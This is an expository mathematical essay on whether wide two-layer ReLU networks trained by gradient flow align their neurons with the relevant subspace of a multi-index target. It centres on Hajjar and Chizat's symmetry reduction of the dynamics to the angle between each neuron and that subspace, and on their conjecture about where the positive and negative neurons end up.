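# Whether wide two-layer networks align with the low-dimensional structure of their target

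## The question and the model in which it is asked

A two-layer neural network computes a weighted sum of simple units called neurons, each of which responds to one direction in the space of inputs. Gradient descent trains the network by adjusting both the directions and the weights in many small steps, until the output approximates a target function. The target often depends on only a few input directions. A common explanation of why neural networks learn such targets well is that training turns the neurons towards those directions. Researchers still don't know whether plain gradient descent does this, even for some very simple targets.

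Suppose the inputs have 30 coordinates and the target is $f^*(x)=|x_1|$, so the other 29 are irrelevant. Two neurons are enough to compute it, because $|x_1|=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,-x_1)$. A real network would have many more, say a thousand, starting in random directions. In 30 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given axis. Its squared component along $x_1$ averages 1/30, which corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees. After training, the error can be negligible whether all thousand neurons have aligned with the $x_1$ axis or many still point elsewhere and their contributions add up to $|x_1|$.

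Statisticians call such a function a multi-index model. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, define it as a function of many variables that depends on its input only through a linear map to a few dimensions. We write it as $f^*(x)=g(x_H)$, where $H$ is a subspace of dimension $d_H$ inside the $d$-dimensional input space and $x_H$ is the orthogonal projection of $x$ onto $H$. We call $H$ the relevant subspace and its orthogonal complement $H^\perp$ the irrelevant part. We take $H$ to be as small as possible, since otherwise the whole input space would always qualify. When $d_H=1$, the target is single-index. For example, $|x_1|$ is single-index, and its $H$ is the $x_1$ axis.

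### The network and how it trains

The network has $m$ neurons. Neuron $j$ has an input weight vector $b_j$ and an output weight $a_j$, and the whole network computes

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,b_j\cdot x).$$

The function $\max(0,z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. There is no bias, meaning no constant added inside the maximum, so doubling the input doubles the output. Multiplying $b_j$ by a positive constant and dividing $a_j$ by the same constant doesn't change the neuron's contribution, which therefore depends only on the direction of $b_j$, the sign of $a_j$, and the product $|a_j|\,\|b_j\|$, called the neuron's mass. A positive neuron has $a_j>0$ and adds to the output, while a negative neuron has $a_j<0$ and subtracts from it.

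Training lowers the population loss, which for squared error is $\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[(f^*(x)-f(x))^2]$. The average runs over the whole distribution of inputs, as if data were unlimited. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, and gradient flow is the idealized version with infinitely small steps. Write $R_t(x)=f^*(x)-f_t(x)$ for the residual, the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted at time $t$. With time rescaled to absorb the factor $1/m$, gradient flow moves each neuron $(a,b)$ according to

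$$\dot a=\mathbb E\big[R_t(x)\max(0,b\cdot x)\big],\qquad \dot b=a\,\mathbb E\big[R_t(x)\,\mathbf 1\{b\cdot x>0\}\,x\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{b\cdot x>0\}$ equals one on inputs that activate the neuron and zero on the others. The right-hand sides depend only on the neuron's own weights and the residual $R_t$, so neurons influence one another only through $R_t$. Relabeling the neurons does not change the dynamics.

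### Infinitely many neurons

Since the labels of the neurons are irrelevant, one can describe the network by the distribution of its neurons over the space of pairs $(a,b)$. Call this distribution $\mu_t$. The sum becomes an integral,

$$f_t(x)=\int a\max(0,b\cdot x)\,d\mu_t(a,b),$$

and nothing now prevents $\mu_t$ from being a smooth density, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network. This is the mean-field limit. The density changes because the neurons underneath it move, so it obeys the same equation as a fluid:

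$$\partial_t\mu_t=-\operatorname{div}(v_t\,\mu_t).$$

Here $v_t(a,b)$ is the velocity $(\dot a,\dot b)$ given above. This equation, called the continuity equation, means that the number of neurons in any region changes only when neurons cross its boundary. A network with finitely many neurons also satisfies it, with $\mu_t$ made of $m$ separate points.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. The comparison explains why training can fail even though the squared loss is a convex function of $\mu$ and so has no bad local minima. Descent in the usual convex sense could delete neurons in one place and create them in another, but gradient flow has to move each neuron along a continuous path. Mathematicians call this motion a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is steepest descent of the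 loss when the distance between two distributions is measured by how far the neurons must move to turn one into the other.

There are two reasons to study the infinite-width limit. First, it describes large finite networks. Mei and colleagues prove that the density closely tracks stochastic gradient descent when the neurons far outnumber the parameters of a single neuron and the steps are small enough. Second, symmetries that hold only roughly in a real network hold exactly in the limit. A continuous distribution of directions can be unchanged by every rotation, which is impossible for a finite set of nonzero vectors in two or more dimensions.

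### The regime in which neurons barely move

Everything above depends on the factor $1/m$ in front of the sum. If the factor were $1/\sqrt m$ and each of the $m$ neurons moved a distance $\delta$ in a helpful direction, the output would change by about $m\cdot\delta/\sqrt m=\sqrt m\,\delta$. Changing the output by order one would then require movements of only about $1/\sqrt m$, which vanish as the network widens. With the factor $1/m$, the same movements change the output by only about $\delta$, so the neurons must move a distance of order one.

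Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the first situation lazy training. They showed that for a general prefactor $\alpha(m)$, and random initial neurons whose outputs average to zero, a wide network is lazy whenever $m\,\alpha(m)$ grows without bound, which makes $1/m$ the critical case. A lazy network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, so it is a kernel method, which fixes its features in advance and fits only their coefficients. A neuron that starts 80 degrees away from the $x_1$ axis ends about 80 degrees away from it, so the neurons cannot align with the axis.

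The size of the initial weights has a similar effect. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on a target built from three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the network's neurons aligned with the directions of the target's three neurons. When the weights were large, the neurons hardly moved. Training loss fell nearly to zero in both runs. In 100 dimensions, the error on new inputs grew with the initial scale. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) places the mean-field regime between this lazy extreme, where neurons hardly move, and the opposite extreme, where initial weights are very small and neurons change direction long before they grow.

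The difference between the regimes bears on the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of the amount of data needed to grow rapidly with the number of input coordinates. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the inputs spread about equally in all directions, a kernel method needs on the order of $d^\ell$ samples to learn the degree-$\ell$ polynomial part of a target, even if the target depends on only a few directions. A kernel method given $H$ in advance would need roughly $d_H^\ell$. For degree 4 with $d=30$ and $d_H=5$, that is 810,000 samples against 625. The theorem is about very large $d$ and ignores constants, so these figures only indicate the size of the gap. The gap is wider for a target consisting of a single ReLU-type neuron. Training one neuron takes about $d\log d$ samples, whereas the error of the corresponding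 kernel method stays bounded away from zero for every sample size polynomial in $d$.

Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that there are two-layer networks with small error whose size depends on $d_H$ and not on $d$. Their construction puts every input weight vector inside $H$, but it leaves open whether training would ever produce such a network, a question that alignment would answer. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describe a popular view that networks first identify a good low-dimensional representation and then fit a model within it. If training alone rotates the input weight vectors into $H$, this view is right in at least one case where one can write down the equations.

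Many of the positive results so far rely on changes to the algorithm. For instance, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of polynomial multi-index targets from a number of samples proportional to $d$, which is about the best possible. But the procedure trains the layers one after the other and stops training the first layer at a chosen time. If the first layer trained for too long, all its neurons would align with the most dominant directions in $H$ and miss the rest. The question here is what happens without such interventions. An answer for infinite width and unlimited data would not by itself give the number of samples a real network needs. In *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) also note as a limitation that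 mean-field arguments often rely on infinite training time.

### Fitting the target and aligning with it

It is easy to run together two statements about a network trained on a multi-index target.

The weaker claim is that the predictor learns $H$, meaning that the output $f_t(x)$ comes to depend only on $x_H$ as training goes on. The stronger claim is neuron alignment, meaning that all the mass that remains after training sits on neurons whose input weights lie in $H$. Alignment implies the weaker claim because if a neuron's input weight vector $b$ lies in $H$, then $b\cdot x=b\cdot x_H$, so the output is a sum of functions of $x_H$ and depends only on $x_H$.

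The converse fails. Take the two neurons that compute $|x_1|$ and add two more, both with input weights along the $x_2$ axis, one with output weight $+1$ and the other with output weight $-1$. The new pair contributes

$$\max(0,x_2)-\max(0,x_2)=0.$$

The network still computes $|x_1|$ exactly, so the predictor has learned $H$ perfectly. Yet half of the mass points along a direction irrelevant to the target. Someone who inferred $H$ from the weights would conclude that the target depends on $x_2$. Further training would not remove the pair, because the residual is zero for every input, which makes both velocities in the equations of motion zero.

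The output depends on the net measure, which is the distribution of positive mass over directions minus the distribution of negative mass. In the example, the pair cancels in the net measure. Misaligned neurons can also be redundant in less obvious ways. Suppose the target is the linear function $x_1$, and let $u=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $w=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ in the plane of the first two coordinates. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, a positive neuron along $u$ and a negative one along $-u$ together give $u\cdot x$. A similar pair gives $w\cdot x$, and the sum is $u\cdot x+w\cdot x=x_1$. The four neurons fit the target exactly, although they all lie at 45 degrees to the $x_1$ axis and no two share a direction. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a linear target there are infinitely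 many misaligned exact fits of this sort at every width from four upwards, and none with two neurons.

Lazy training can also produce the first property without the second. Chizat and colleagues point out that a lazy network of growing width can still bring the population loss down to its minimum if its kernel is rich enough, though perhaps unreasonably slowly in high dimension. Its predictor would then depend only on $x_H$, even though its neurons had barely changed direction.

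An experiment therefore has to measure the two properties separately. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, does so for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. For the predictor, Kumar compares $H$ with the leading directions of the matrix $\mathbb E[\nabla f(x)\nabla f(x)^\top]$, the average outer product of the output's gradient with itself. For the four-neuron version of $|x_1|$ above, the gradient is $\pm e_1$, where $e_1$ is the unit vector along $x_1$, so the matrix is $e_1e_1^\top$. It has no $x_2$ component because the idle pair cancels in $\nabla f$. Detecting the pair requires the angles between the individual neurons and $H$, which Kumar also records.

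### Hajjar and Chizat's setting, and their conjecture

In *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, Hajjar and Chizat (2023) study the stronger statement for plain gradient flow on the population loss, in the mean-field limit, with both layers trained at once. Their assumptions are restrictive, and each serves a purpose.

The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, so no direction stands out in the data, and any alignment of the neurons with $H$ must come from the target. Because the output of a ReLU network without bias scales in proportion to the length of its input, the network's values on the sphere determine its values everywhere. Hajjar and Chizat expect that other rotationally symmetric input distributions would also work, though the proofs would be harder.

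At the start, the output weights are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere, independently of the output weights. Initializing the layers independently is standard practice, and the uniform distribution favours no direction. Because the signs are equally likely and independent of the input weights, positive and negative neurons start with the same distribution and cancel, so the network initially outputs zero.

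These choices give $|a|=\|b\|$ for every neuron, an assumption that Hajjar and Chizat describe as technical. ReLU has a kink at zero, and the condition helps to ensure that the flow is well defined in spite of it. Gradient flow preserves the condition. From the equations of motion,

$$\frac{d}{dt}a^2=2a\,\mathbb E\big[R_t(x)\max(0,b\cdot x)\big]=\frac{d}{dt}\|b\|^2,$$

so the difference $a^2-\|b\|^2$ never changes. This has a useful consequence for signs. The rate of change of $a$ is at most $\|b\|=|a|$ times the root-mean-square residual, and that residual never rises above its initial value. So $|a|$ can shrink no faster than exponentially and cannot reach zero in finite time. A positive neuron stays positive for the whole of training and a negative one stays negative, which makes it meaningful to ask what becomes of each group.

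A network whose output scales with its input can only represent functions that scale the same way, and the length of a vector is a natural choice. Hajjar and Chizat therefore study the target $f^*(x)=\|x_H\|$, the length of the projection of $x$ onto $H$. When $H$ is the $x_1$ axis, this is $|x_1|$.

They conjecture that, as training time goes to infinity, the positive neurons concentrate on $H$ and the negative neurons lose all their mass. Every neuron starts with mass 1, and the total number of neurons is normalized to one, so the positive and negative groups each start with a total mass of ½. For $|x_1|$, the negative total would have to fall to zero and the positive total would have to grow to 2, with mass 1 along $+x_1$ and mass 1 along $-x_1$, as in the two-neuron formula from the beginning.

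The conjecture describes a limit that the network does not reach in finite time. In Hajjar and Chizat's simulations, even the predictor still depends slightly on the irrelevant part of the input, though this dependence fades as training continues. They could not prove that the neurons converge to $H$ and left it as an open problem, with numerical evidence in its favour. Proving that the error goes to zero would not be enough, because different arrangements of neurons can fit this target perfectly. A proof has to track the neurons themselves, and this target is symmetric enough that each neuron's direction can be described by a single number, its angle to $H$.

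## How symmetry reduces training to the motion of one angle

An infinitely wide network with 30 inputs is a distribution over 31 numbers, a neuron's 30 input weights and its output weight. For the target $\|x_H\|$, Hajjar and Chizat replace this distribution, without loss, with a pair of distributions over a single number, the angle between a neuron and $H$. This works because rotations that preserve the target also preserve the training dynamics, and because a ReLU neuron's output scales with its weights.

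### The network keeps the symmetries of the target

Let $T$ be a rotation or reflection of the input space with $f^*(Tx)=f^*(x)$ for every $x$. If $f^*(x)=|x_1|$, for example, $T$ can be the reflection that flips the sign of $x_2$. Hajjar and Chizat prove that the neuron distribution $\mu_t$ is symmetric under $(a,b)\mapsto(a,Tb)$ at every time $t$, and that the predictor satisfies $f_t(Tx)=f_t(x)$. In the example, each neuron with input weights $(b_1,b_2,b_3,\dots)$ has a mirror image with input weights $(b_1,-b_2,b_3,\dots)$ and the same output weight, and the two remain mirror images throughout training.

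The proof compares the network with a copy of itself in which every input weight vector $b$ has become $T^{-1}b$. Because $T$ preserves inner products, $(T^{-1}b)\cdot x=b\cdot(Tx)$. The copy therefore computes $f_t(Tx)$, and its residual at $x$ is $R_t(Tx)$. The velocity that gradient flow would give to the input weights of a neuron in the copy is

$$a\,\mathbb E\big[R_t(Tx)\,\mathbf 1\{b\cdot Tx>0\}\,x\big]=T^{-1}\Big(a\,\mathbb E\big[R_t(y)\,\mathbf 1\{b\cdot y>0\}\,y\big]\Big).$$

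The equality comes from substituting $y=Tx$, which has the same distribution as $x$ because the inputs are uniform on the sphere. The right-hand side is $T^{-1}$ applied to the velocity of the original neuron, which is the copy's velocity. The same substitution works for the output weights, so the copy also follows gradient flow on the same loss. It also starts from the same distribution, since the initial input weights are equally likely to point in any direction and are independent of the output weights. If gradient flow from a given start is unique, the two distributions agree at all later times, which proves the symmetry.

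For ReLU, uniqueness needs a separate proof. If a neuron's input weights $b$ are close to zero but its output weight $a$ is not, a tiny change in $b$ can rotate the half-space of inputs that activate the neuron by a large angle, and the velocity of $b$ jumps. Standard theorems on differential equations don't apply when there are such jumps. Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, avoids the problem by using the conserved quantity $\|b\|^2-a^2$. If $|a|\le\|b\|$ holds at the start, it continues to hold, so $a$ is small wherever $b$ is small and the jump disappears. Under this condition, Wojtowytsch proves that the flow exists and is unique, provided that rotating a half-space slightly moves only a small share of the inputs across its boundary. Inputs uniform on the sphere meet that requirement. Hajjar and Chizat's assumption $|a|=\|b\|$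 is the boundary case of the condition.

Hajjar and Chizat note that the symmetry argument also covers other activation functions, networks with biases, and any input distribution that shares the target's symmetry, as long as the flow is unique. Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024), in *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, extend it from a single $T$ to any compact group of symmetries, and from single neurons to units that can be multilayer networks. They assume bounded and differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU. They ran experiments with 5 to 5,000 units on a target that respects the swapping of two coordinates. The trained distribution came closer to exact symmetry as the number of units grew, as expected for a property of the infinite-width limit.

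Hajjar and Chizat also prove a result for targets that change sign under a map $T$, meaning $f^*(Tx)=-f^*(x)$. Then $\mu_t$ is symmetric under $(a,b)\mapsto(-a,Tb)$, so every positive neuron has a negative partner. The linear target $x_1$ is an example, with $T(x)=-x$. The target $\|x_H\|$ is never negative, so no $T$ can reverse its sign, and no symmetry of this kind pairs its positive neurons with its negative ones.

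### What symmetry implies for the predictor

Every $T$ that fixes each point of $H$ and rotates or reflects $H^\perp$ leaves a multi-index target, and hence the predictor $f_t$, unchanged. If two inputs have the same projection onto $H$ and their projections onto $H^\perp$ have the same length, some such $T$ maps one input to the other, so $f_t$ takes the same value at both. The predictor therefore depends on $x$ only through $x_H$ and the length $\|x_\perp\|$, where $x_\perp$ is the projection of $x$ onto $H^\perp$. In 30 dimensions with $d_H=5$, this length replaces 25 irrelevant coordinates.

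The network's output does depend on $\|x_\perp\|$ during training. At the start the network outputs zero, so the residual for the target $\|x_H\|$ is $\|x_H\|$ itself, which is positive at almost every input. Every output weight therefore rises, at rate $\mathbb E[\|x_H\|\max(0,b\cdot x)]>0$, and this raises the output at every nonzero input, including those in $H^\perp$, where the target is zero. The first movement of the input weights also raises the output there. A network without bias outputs zero at the origin, so if its output depended only on $x_H$, it would be zero on all of $H^\perp$. The dependence on $\|x_\perp\|$ is absent at time zero, appears as soon as training begins, and has to fade if the predictor is to learn $H$. It did fade during training in Hajjar and Chizat's simulation with 1,024 neurons, $d=20$ and $d_H=5$.

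### From weights to directions and masses

The next step uses the scaling property of ReLU and works for any target. Write a neuron's input weights as $b=\|b\|u$, where $u$ is a unit vector, and define

$$g_t(u)=\mathbb E\big[R_t(x)\max(0,u\cdot x)\big].$$

This is the correlation between the residual and a neuron of unit mass pointing along $u$. Where $g_t(u)$ is positive, a little more positive mass in direction $u$ would lower the loss. The equations of motion give $\dot a=\|b\|\,g_t(u)$, and the length of $b$ changes at rate $a\,g_t(u)$. Let $s$ be the sign of $a$. Since $|a|=\|b\|$, the mass $|a|\,\|b\|$ changes at the rate

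$$s\,\big(\|b\|^2+a^2\big)\,g_t(u)=2s\,g_t(u)\,|a|\,\|b\|.$$

The direction changes through the part of $\dot b$ perpendicular to $b$, which is $a$ times the gradient of $g_t$ along the sphere. Dividing by $\|b\|$ gives

$$\dot u=\frac{a}{\|b\|}\nabla g_t(u)=s\,\nabla g_t(u).$$

Without the assumption $|a|=\|b\|$, two neurons with the same direction, sign and mass could have different ratios $a/\|b\|$ and turn at different speeds, so we would have to track that ratio as well as directions and masses. With the assumption, a neuron's turning speed doesn't depend on its mass, and its mass grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to itself. Chizat (2019), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, studies a general class of particle methods with these two properties and shows that the individual particles then matter only through the total mass at each position.

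For the network, this means one can add up the mass in each direction and forget the individual neurons. Let $\nu_t^+$ be the distribution of positive neurons' mass over the unit sphere, and $\nu_t^-$ the same for negative neurons. For a set $A$ of directions,

$$\nu_t^{\pm}(A)=\int_{\pm a>0,\ b/\|b\|\in A}|a|\,\|b\|\,d\mu_t(a,b).$$

The difference $\nu_t^+-\nu_t^-$ is the net measure, and the predictor is $f_t(x)=\int\max(0,u\cdot x)\,d(\nu_t^+-\nu_t^-)(u)$. Hajjar and Chizat show that the two distributions satisfy

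$$\partial_t\nu_t^\pm=-\operatorname{div}\big(\pm\nabla g_t\,\nu_t^\pm\big)\pm2g_t\,\nu_t^\pm.$$

The first term on the right moves mass along the sphere, and the second makes it grow or shrink in place. This kind of equation is a Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao gradient flow, which is steepest descent of the loss under a distance that accounts for both moving mass (the Wasserstein part) and creating or destroying it in place (the Fisher–Rao part). Using this distance adds no assumption about training, because the number of neurons stays fixed in the full weight space and mass on the sphere appears or disappears only as weights get longer or shorter. Growth is multiplicative, so a direction with no mass stays empty until mass moves in from neighbouring directions.

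### From directions to an angle

Any direction can be written as

$$u=\cos\theta\,z+\sin\theta\,w,$$

where $z$ is a unit vector in $H$, $w$ is a unit vector in $H^\perp$, and $\theta$, between 0 and 90 degrees, is the angle between $u$ and $H$. The symmetries of a multi-index target rotate $w$ freely and leave $\theta$ and $z$ alone. The mass at given $\theta$ and $z$ is therefore spread evenly over all $w$, so anyone who knows how much mass there is at each $(\theta,z)$ can reconstruct $\nu_t^+$ and $\nu_t^-$ completely. Hajjar and Chizat conclude that for any target $g(x_H)$ the dynamics close on the pair $(\theta,z)$, meaning that the velocities and growth rates depend only on the distributions of mass over that pair. With $d=30$ and $d_H=5$, the sphere of directions has 29 dimensions, and the reduced space has five, one for $\theta$ and four for $z$. Abbe and co-authors had found a similar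 reduction for inputs with coordinates $\pm1$, where the angle drops out as well.

In these coordinates the velocity of $z$ contains a factor $1/\cos\theta$. A neuron almost perpendicular to $H$ has only a short projection onto $H$, so a small movement of the neuron can turn that projection through a large angle. At exactly 90 degrees $z$ is undefined. For the target $\|x_H\|$ one can drop $z$, which removes this complication.

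The target $\|x_H\|$ scales with its input, which avoids a conflict between alignment and a perfect fit. The conflict arises for the target $x_1^2$, which is also single-index. A network whose neurons all lie on the $x_1$ axis computes some combination of $\max(0,x_1)$ and $\max(0,-x_1)$, and no such combination equals $x_1^2$ on the unit sphere. Neurons spread over all directions can fit it exactly. If the net measure has density $\alpha+\beta u_1^2$, the output on the sphere has the form $\alpha'+\beta'x_1^2$, which equals $x_1^2$ for a suitable choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Maass Martínez and Fontbona construct a counterexample of the same type in their setting, a symmetric problem in which the best network made only of units fixed by the symmetry has a strictly higher loss than the best network overall.

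### The equations for the angle

Rotations within $H$ leave $\|x_H\|$ unchanged too. The mass at a given $\theta$ is then spread evenly over $z$ as well as $w$, and only the angle remains. Let $\tau_t^+$ and $\tau_t^-$ be the distributions of positive and negative mass over $\theta$. Hajjar and Chizat prove that

$$\partial_t\tau_t^+=-\partial_\theta\big(V_t\,\tau_t^+\big)+2G_t\,\tau_t^+,\qquad \partial_t\tau_t^-=+\partial_\theta\big(V_t\,\tau_t^-\big)-2G_t\,\tau_t^-,$$

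with

$$G_t(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[R_t(x)\max(0,\;x^H_1\cos\theta+x^\perp_1\sin\theta)\big],\qquad V_t(\theta)=G_t'(\theta).$$

Here $x_1^H$ and $x_1^\perp$ are the coordinates of the input along one fixed unit vector in $H$ and one in $H^\perp$, and by symmetry it makes no difference which vectors one picks. $G_t(\theta)$ is the value of $g_t$ at any direction that makes an angle $\theta$ with $H$. $V_t$ is its derivative because neurons move along the gradient of $g_t$, and the gradient of a function that depends only on $\theta$ points along $\theta$. For a single neuron with mass $c$ the equations become

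$$\dot\theta=\pm V_t(\theta),\qquad \dot c=\pm2G_t(\theta)\,c,$$

with the plus sign for positive neurons and the minus sign for negative ones, so the two kinds move in opposite directions when they are at the same angle.

For these equations to stand alone, one must be able to compute the residual from $\tau_t^+$ and $\tau_t^-$. An input on the unit sphere also makes some angle $\varphi$ with $H$, and the target there is $\cos\varphi$. The average response of all neurons at angle $\theta$ to such an input is

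$$k(\theta,\varphi)=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;r\cos\theta\cos\varphi+s\sin\theta\sin\varphi)\big],$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the first coordinates of two independent random unit vectors, one in $H$ and one in $H^\perp$. The predictor at angle $\varphi$ is then $\int k(\theta,\varphi)\,d(\tau_t^+-\tau_t^-)(\theta)$, and

$$G_t(\theta)=\mathbb E_\varphi\Big[\Big(\cos\varphi-\int k(\theta',\varphi)\,d(\tau_t^+-\tau_t^-)(\theta')\Big)\,k(\theta,\varphi)\Big].$$

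The dimensions $d$ and $d_H$ enter only through the distributions of $r$, $s$ and $\varphi$. Hajjar and Chizat also show that the loss of the full network equals the loss computed from the two angle distributions, and that the two distributions jointly follow a Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao gradient flow of that loss.

All of this can be written out by hand for the target $|x_1|$ in the plane, where $d=2$ and $d_H=1$. There $r$ and $s$ are just random signs, and averaging over the four combinations gives

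$$k(\theta,\varphi)=\tfrac12\max(\cos\theta\cos\varphi,\;\sin\theta\sin\varphi).$$

At time zero the predictor is zero and $\varphi$ is uniform between 0 and $\pi/2$, so the integral for $G_0$ is elementary:

$$G_0(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}-\theta\Big)\cos\theta+\sin\theta\Big],\qquad V_0(\theta)=-\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}-\theta\Big)\sin\theta.$$

At 45 degrees this gives $G_0\approx0.20$ and $V_0\approx-0.09$. A positive neuron at that angle turns towards $H$ at about 5 degrees per unit of time, while its mass grows at a rate of 40 percent per unit of time. A negative neuron turns away from $H$ and loses mass at the same rates.

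The velocity $V_t$ is zero at both ends of the range, at all times and in every dimension. At $\theta=0$ it is $V_t(0)=\mathbb E[R_t(x)\,\mathbf 1\{x_1^H>0\}\,x_1^\perp]$. Flipping the sign of $x_1^\perp$ changes neither the residual nor the indicator, so the expectation is zero. The same argument works at 90 degrees if we flip the sign of $x_1^H$ instead. Neurons that start in $H$ or perpendicular to it therefore stay there. A neuron that starts in between cannot reach either end in finite time, because its velocity shrinks at least in proportion to the remaining distance. It can therefore align with $H$ only in the limit of infinite training time.

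### Where the neurons start

The initial distributions are

$$d\tau_0^\pm(\theta)=\frac{1}{B\big(\tfrac{d_H}{2},\tfrac{d-d_H}{2}\big)}\cos^{d_H-1}\theta\,\sin^{d-d_H-1}\theta\,d\theta,$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, which here only sets the total. The powers come from geometry. The directions at angle $\theta$ form a sphere of radius $\cos\theta$ inside $H$ combined with a sphere of radius $\sin\theta$ inside $H^\perp$, and the density is proportional to the product of their surface areas. Each of the two distributions integrates to ½, the starting mass of each sign.

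When $H$ is a small part of the space, the power of the sine dominates and nearly all the mass starts far from $H$. The mean of $\cos^2\theta$ is $d_H/d$. Hajjar and Chizat simulate the reduced equations with $d=30$ and $d_H=5$, which gives a mean of 1/6, so a typical neuron starts about 66 degrees from $H$. One standard deviation of $\cos^2\theta$ either side of the mean covers angles from about 59 to 74 degrees, and fewer than one neuron in a million starts within 30 degrees of $H$. If the conjecture is right, the positive mass has to end up at an angle where almost no neurons start.

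### What the equations leave open

The reduction describes exactly how the neurons move, but symmetry alone doesn't determine where they end up. Maass Martínez and Fontbona distinguish two senses in which a distribution of neurons can be symmetric. It is weakly invariant if the symmetries map the distribution to itself, and strongly invariant if they leave every neuron in place. The rotations and reflections of $H^\perp$ leave a neuron in place only if its input weights lie in $H$, so strong invariance is the same as neuron alignment. They prove that gradient flow preserves each property for their smoother activations, and the calculation of $V_t(0)=0$ above shows that it preserves strong invariance for ReLU here. But Hajjar and Chizat's network starts with neurons in every direction, so its distribution is only weakly invariant, and no preservation result can show that it becomes strongly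 invariant.

The loss does fall along the reduced flow. From the equations for $\theta$ and $c$, its rate of change is

$$-\int\big(V_t^2+2G_t^2\big)\,d(\tau_t^++\tau_t^-),$$

so the motion stops only when $G_t$ and $V_t$ both vanish wherever there is mass. The conjectured end state satisfies this condition, and so does every other perfect fit, such as the aligned solution with cancelling positive and negative mass added at 45 degrees. There are also resting states that fit badly. In the plane, put positive mass $4/\pi$ at 90 degrees and nothing anywhere else. The network then computes $\tfrac{2}{\pi}|x_2|$, which is the best multiple of $|x_2|$ for approximating $|x_1|$. Both $G$ and $V$ vanish at 90 degrees, and training from this state would never move a neuron.

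The initial distribution puts mass at every angle, so the network does not start in any of these states, but it could still approach one. Ruling this out requires tracking $G_t$ and $V_t$ throughout training. Both depend on all the neurons through the residual, so the formulas for time zero cannot be relied on late in training, when the network has fitted most of the target and the residual is small and may have either sign.

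Whether the negative mass vanishes also depends on how fast the error falls. A negative neuron's mass at time $t$ is its initial mass times $\exp\big(-2\int_0^tG_s(\theta_s)\,ds\big)$, where $\theta_s$ is its angle at time $s$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|G_s|$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2d}$ times the root-mean-square error at time $s$, so the negative mass can vanish only if the integral of that error over all time is infinite. An error that fell in proportion to $1/t$ would allow this, but if the error fell exponentially, some negative mass would always remain and the conjecture would be false.

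## Why positive and negative neurons move in opposite directions

Let $\varepsilon$ be $+1$ for a positive neuron and $-1$ for a negative one. The equations for a neuron's mass $c$ and angle $\theta$ then take a single form for both signs:

$$\dot c=2\varepsilon\,G_t(\theta)\,c,\qquad \dot\theta=\varepsilon\,G_t'(\theta).$$

Hajjar and Chizat use this form in their simulations. Where $G_t$ is positive, positive neurons gain mass and negative neurons lose it. Positive neurons move up the gradient of $G_t$, and negative neurons move down it.

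A neuron grows at rate $2\varepsilon G_t(\theta)$ and turns at a velocity equal to half the derivative of that rate. So a neuron of either sign turns in the direction that increases its growth rate. A growing positive neuron turns to where it will grow faster, and a shrinking negative neuron turns to where it will shrink more slowly.

### Why a neuron keeps its sign

As long as $|a|=\|b\|$, an output weight cannot reach zero in finite time, so it keeps its sign. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves the same property for training on finitely many examples.

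Without the balance between the layers, signs can change. For example, if the target is $|x_1|$ in the plane and a neuron has $a=-0.01$ and an input weight vector of length 1 along the $x_1$ axis, its output weight initially rises at a rate of about 1/4 and becomes positive after about 0.04 units of time. A sign change is possible only when the input weights are larger than the output weight. If $|a|>\|b\|$ at the start, the conserved difference $a^2-\|b\|^2$ is positive and $a^2$ can never fall below it, so $a$ cannot change sign. Wojtowytsch's proof that the flow is well defined requires $|a|\le\|b\|$, so equality is the only case covered by both that proof and the argument that signs are preserved.

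The sizes of $a$ and $b$ don't always have to be equal. For a linear target, Tsikouras and colleagues start the network at a very small scale and let the two sizes differ by up to 25 percent. They prove that, with high probability, no output weight changes sign before stochastic gradient descent has fitted the target.

### The first push, in the smallest case

For $|x_1|$ in the plane, the initial function $G_0$ falls steadily from 1/4 on $H$ to $1/(2\pi)\approx0.16$ on $H^\perp$. Because $G_0$ is positive everywhere, every positive neuron initially gains mass, at 50 percent per unit of time on $H$ and 32 percent on $H^\perp$. Every negative neuron loses mass at the same rate as a positive neuron in its direction would gain it. At angles in between, positive neurons turn towards $H$ and negative neurons towards $H^\perp$.

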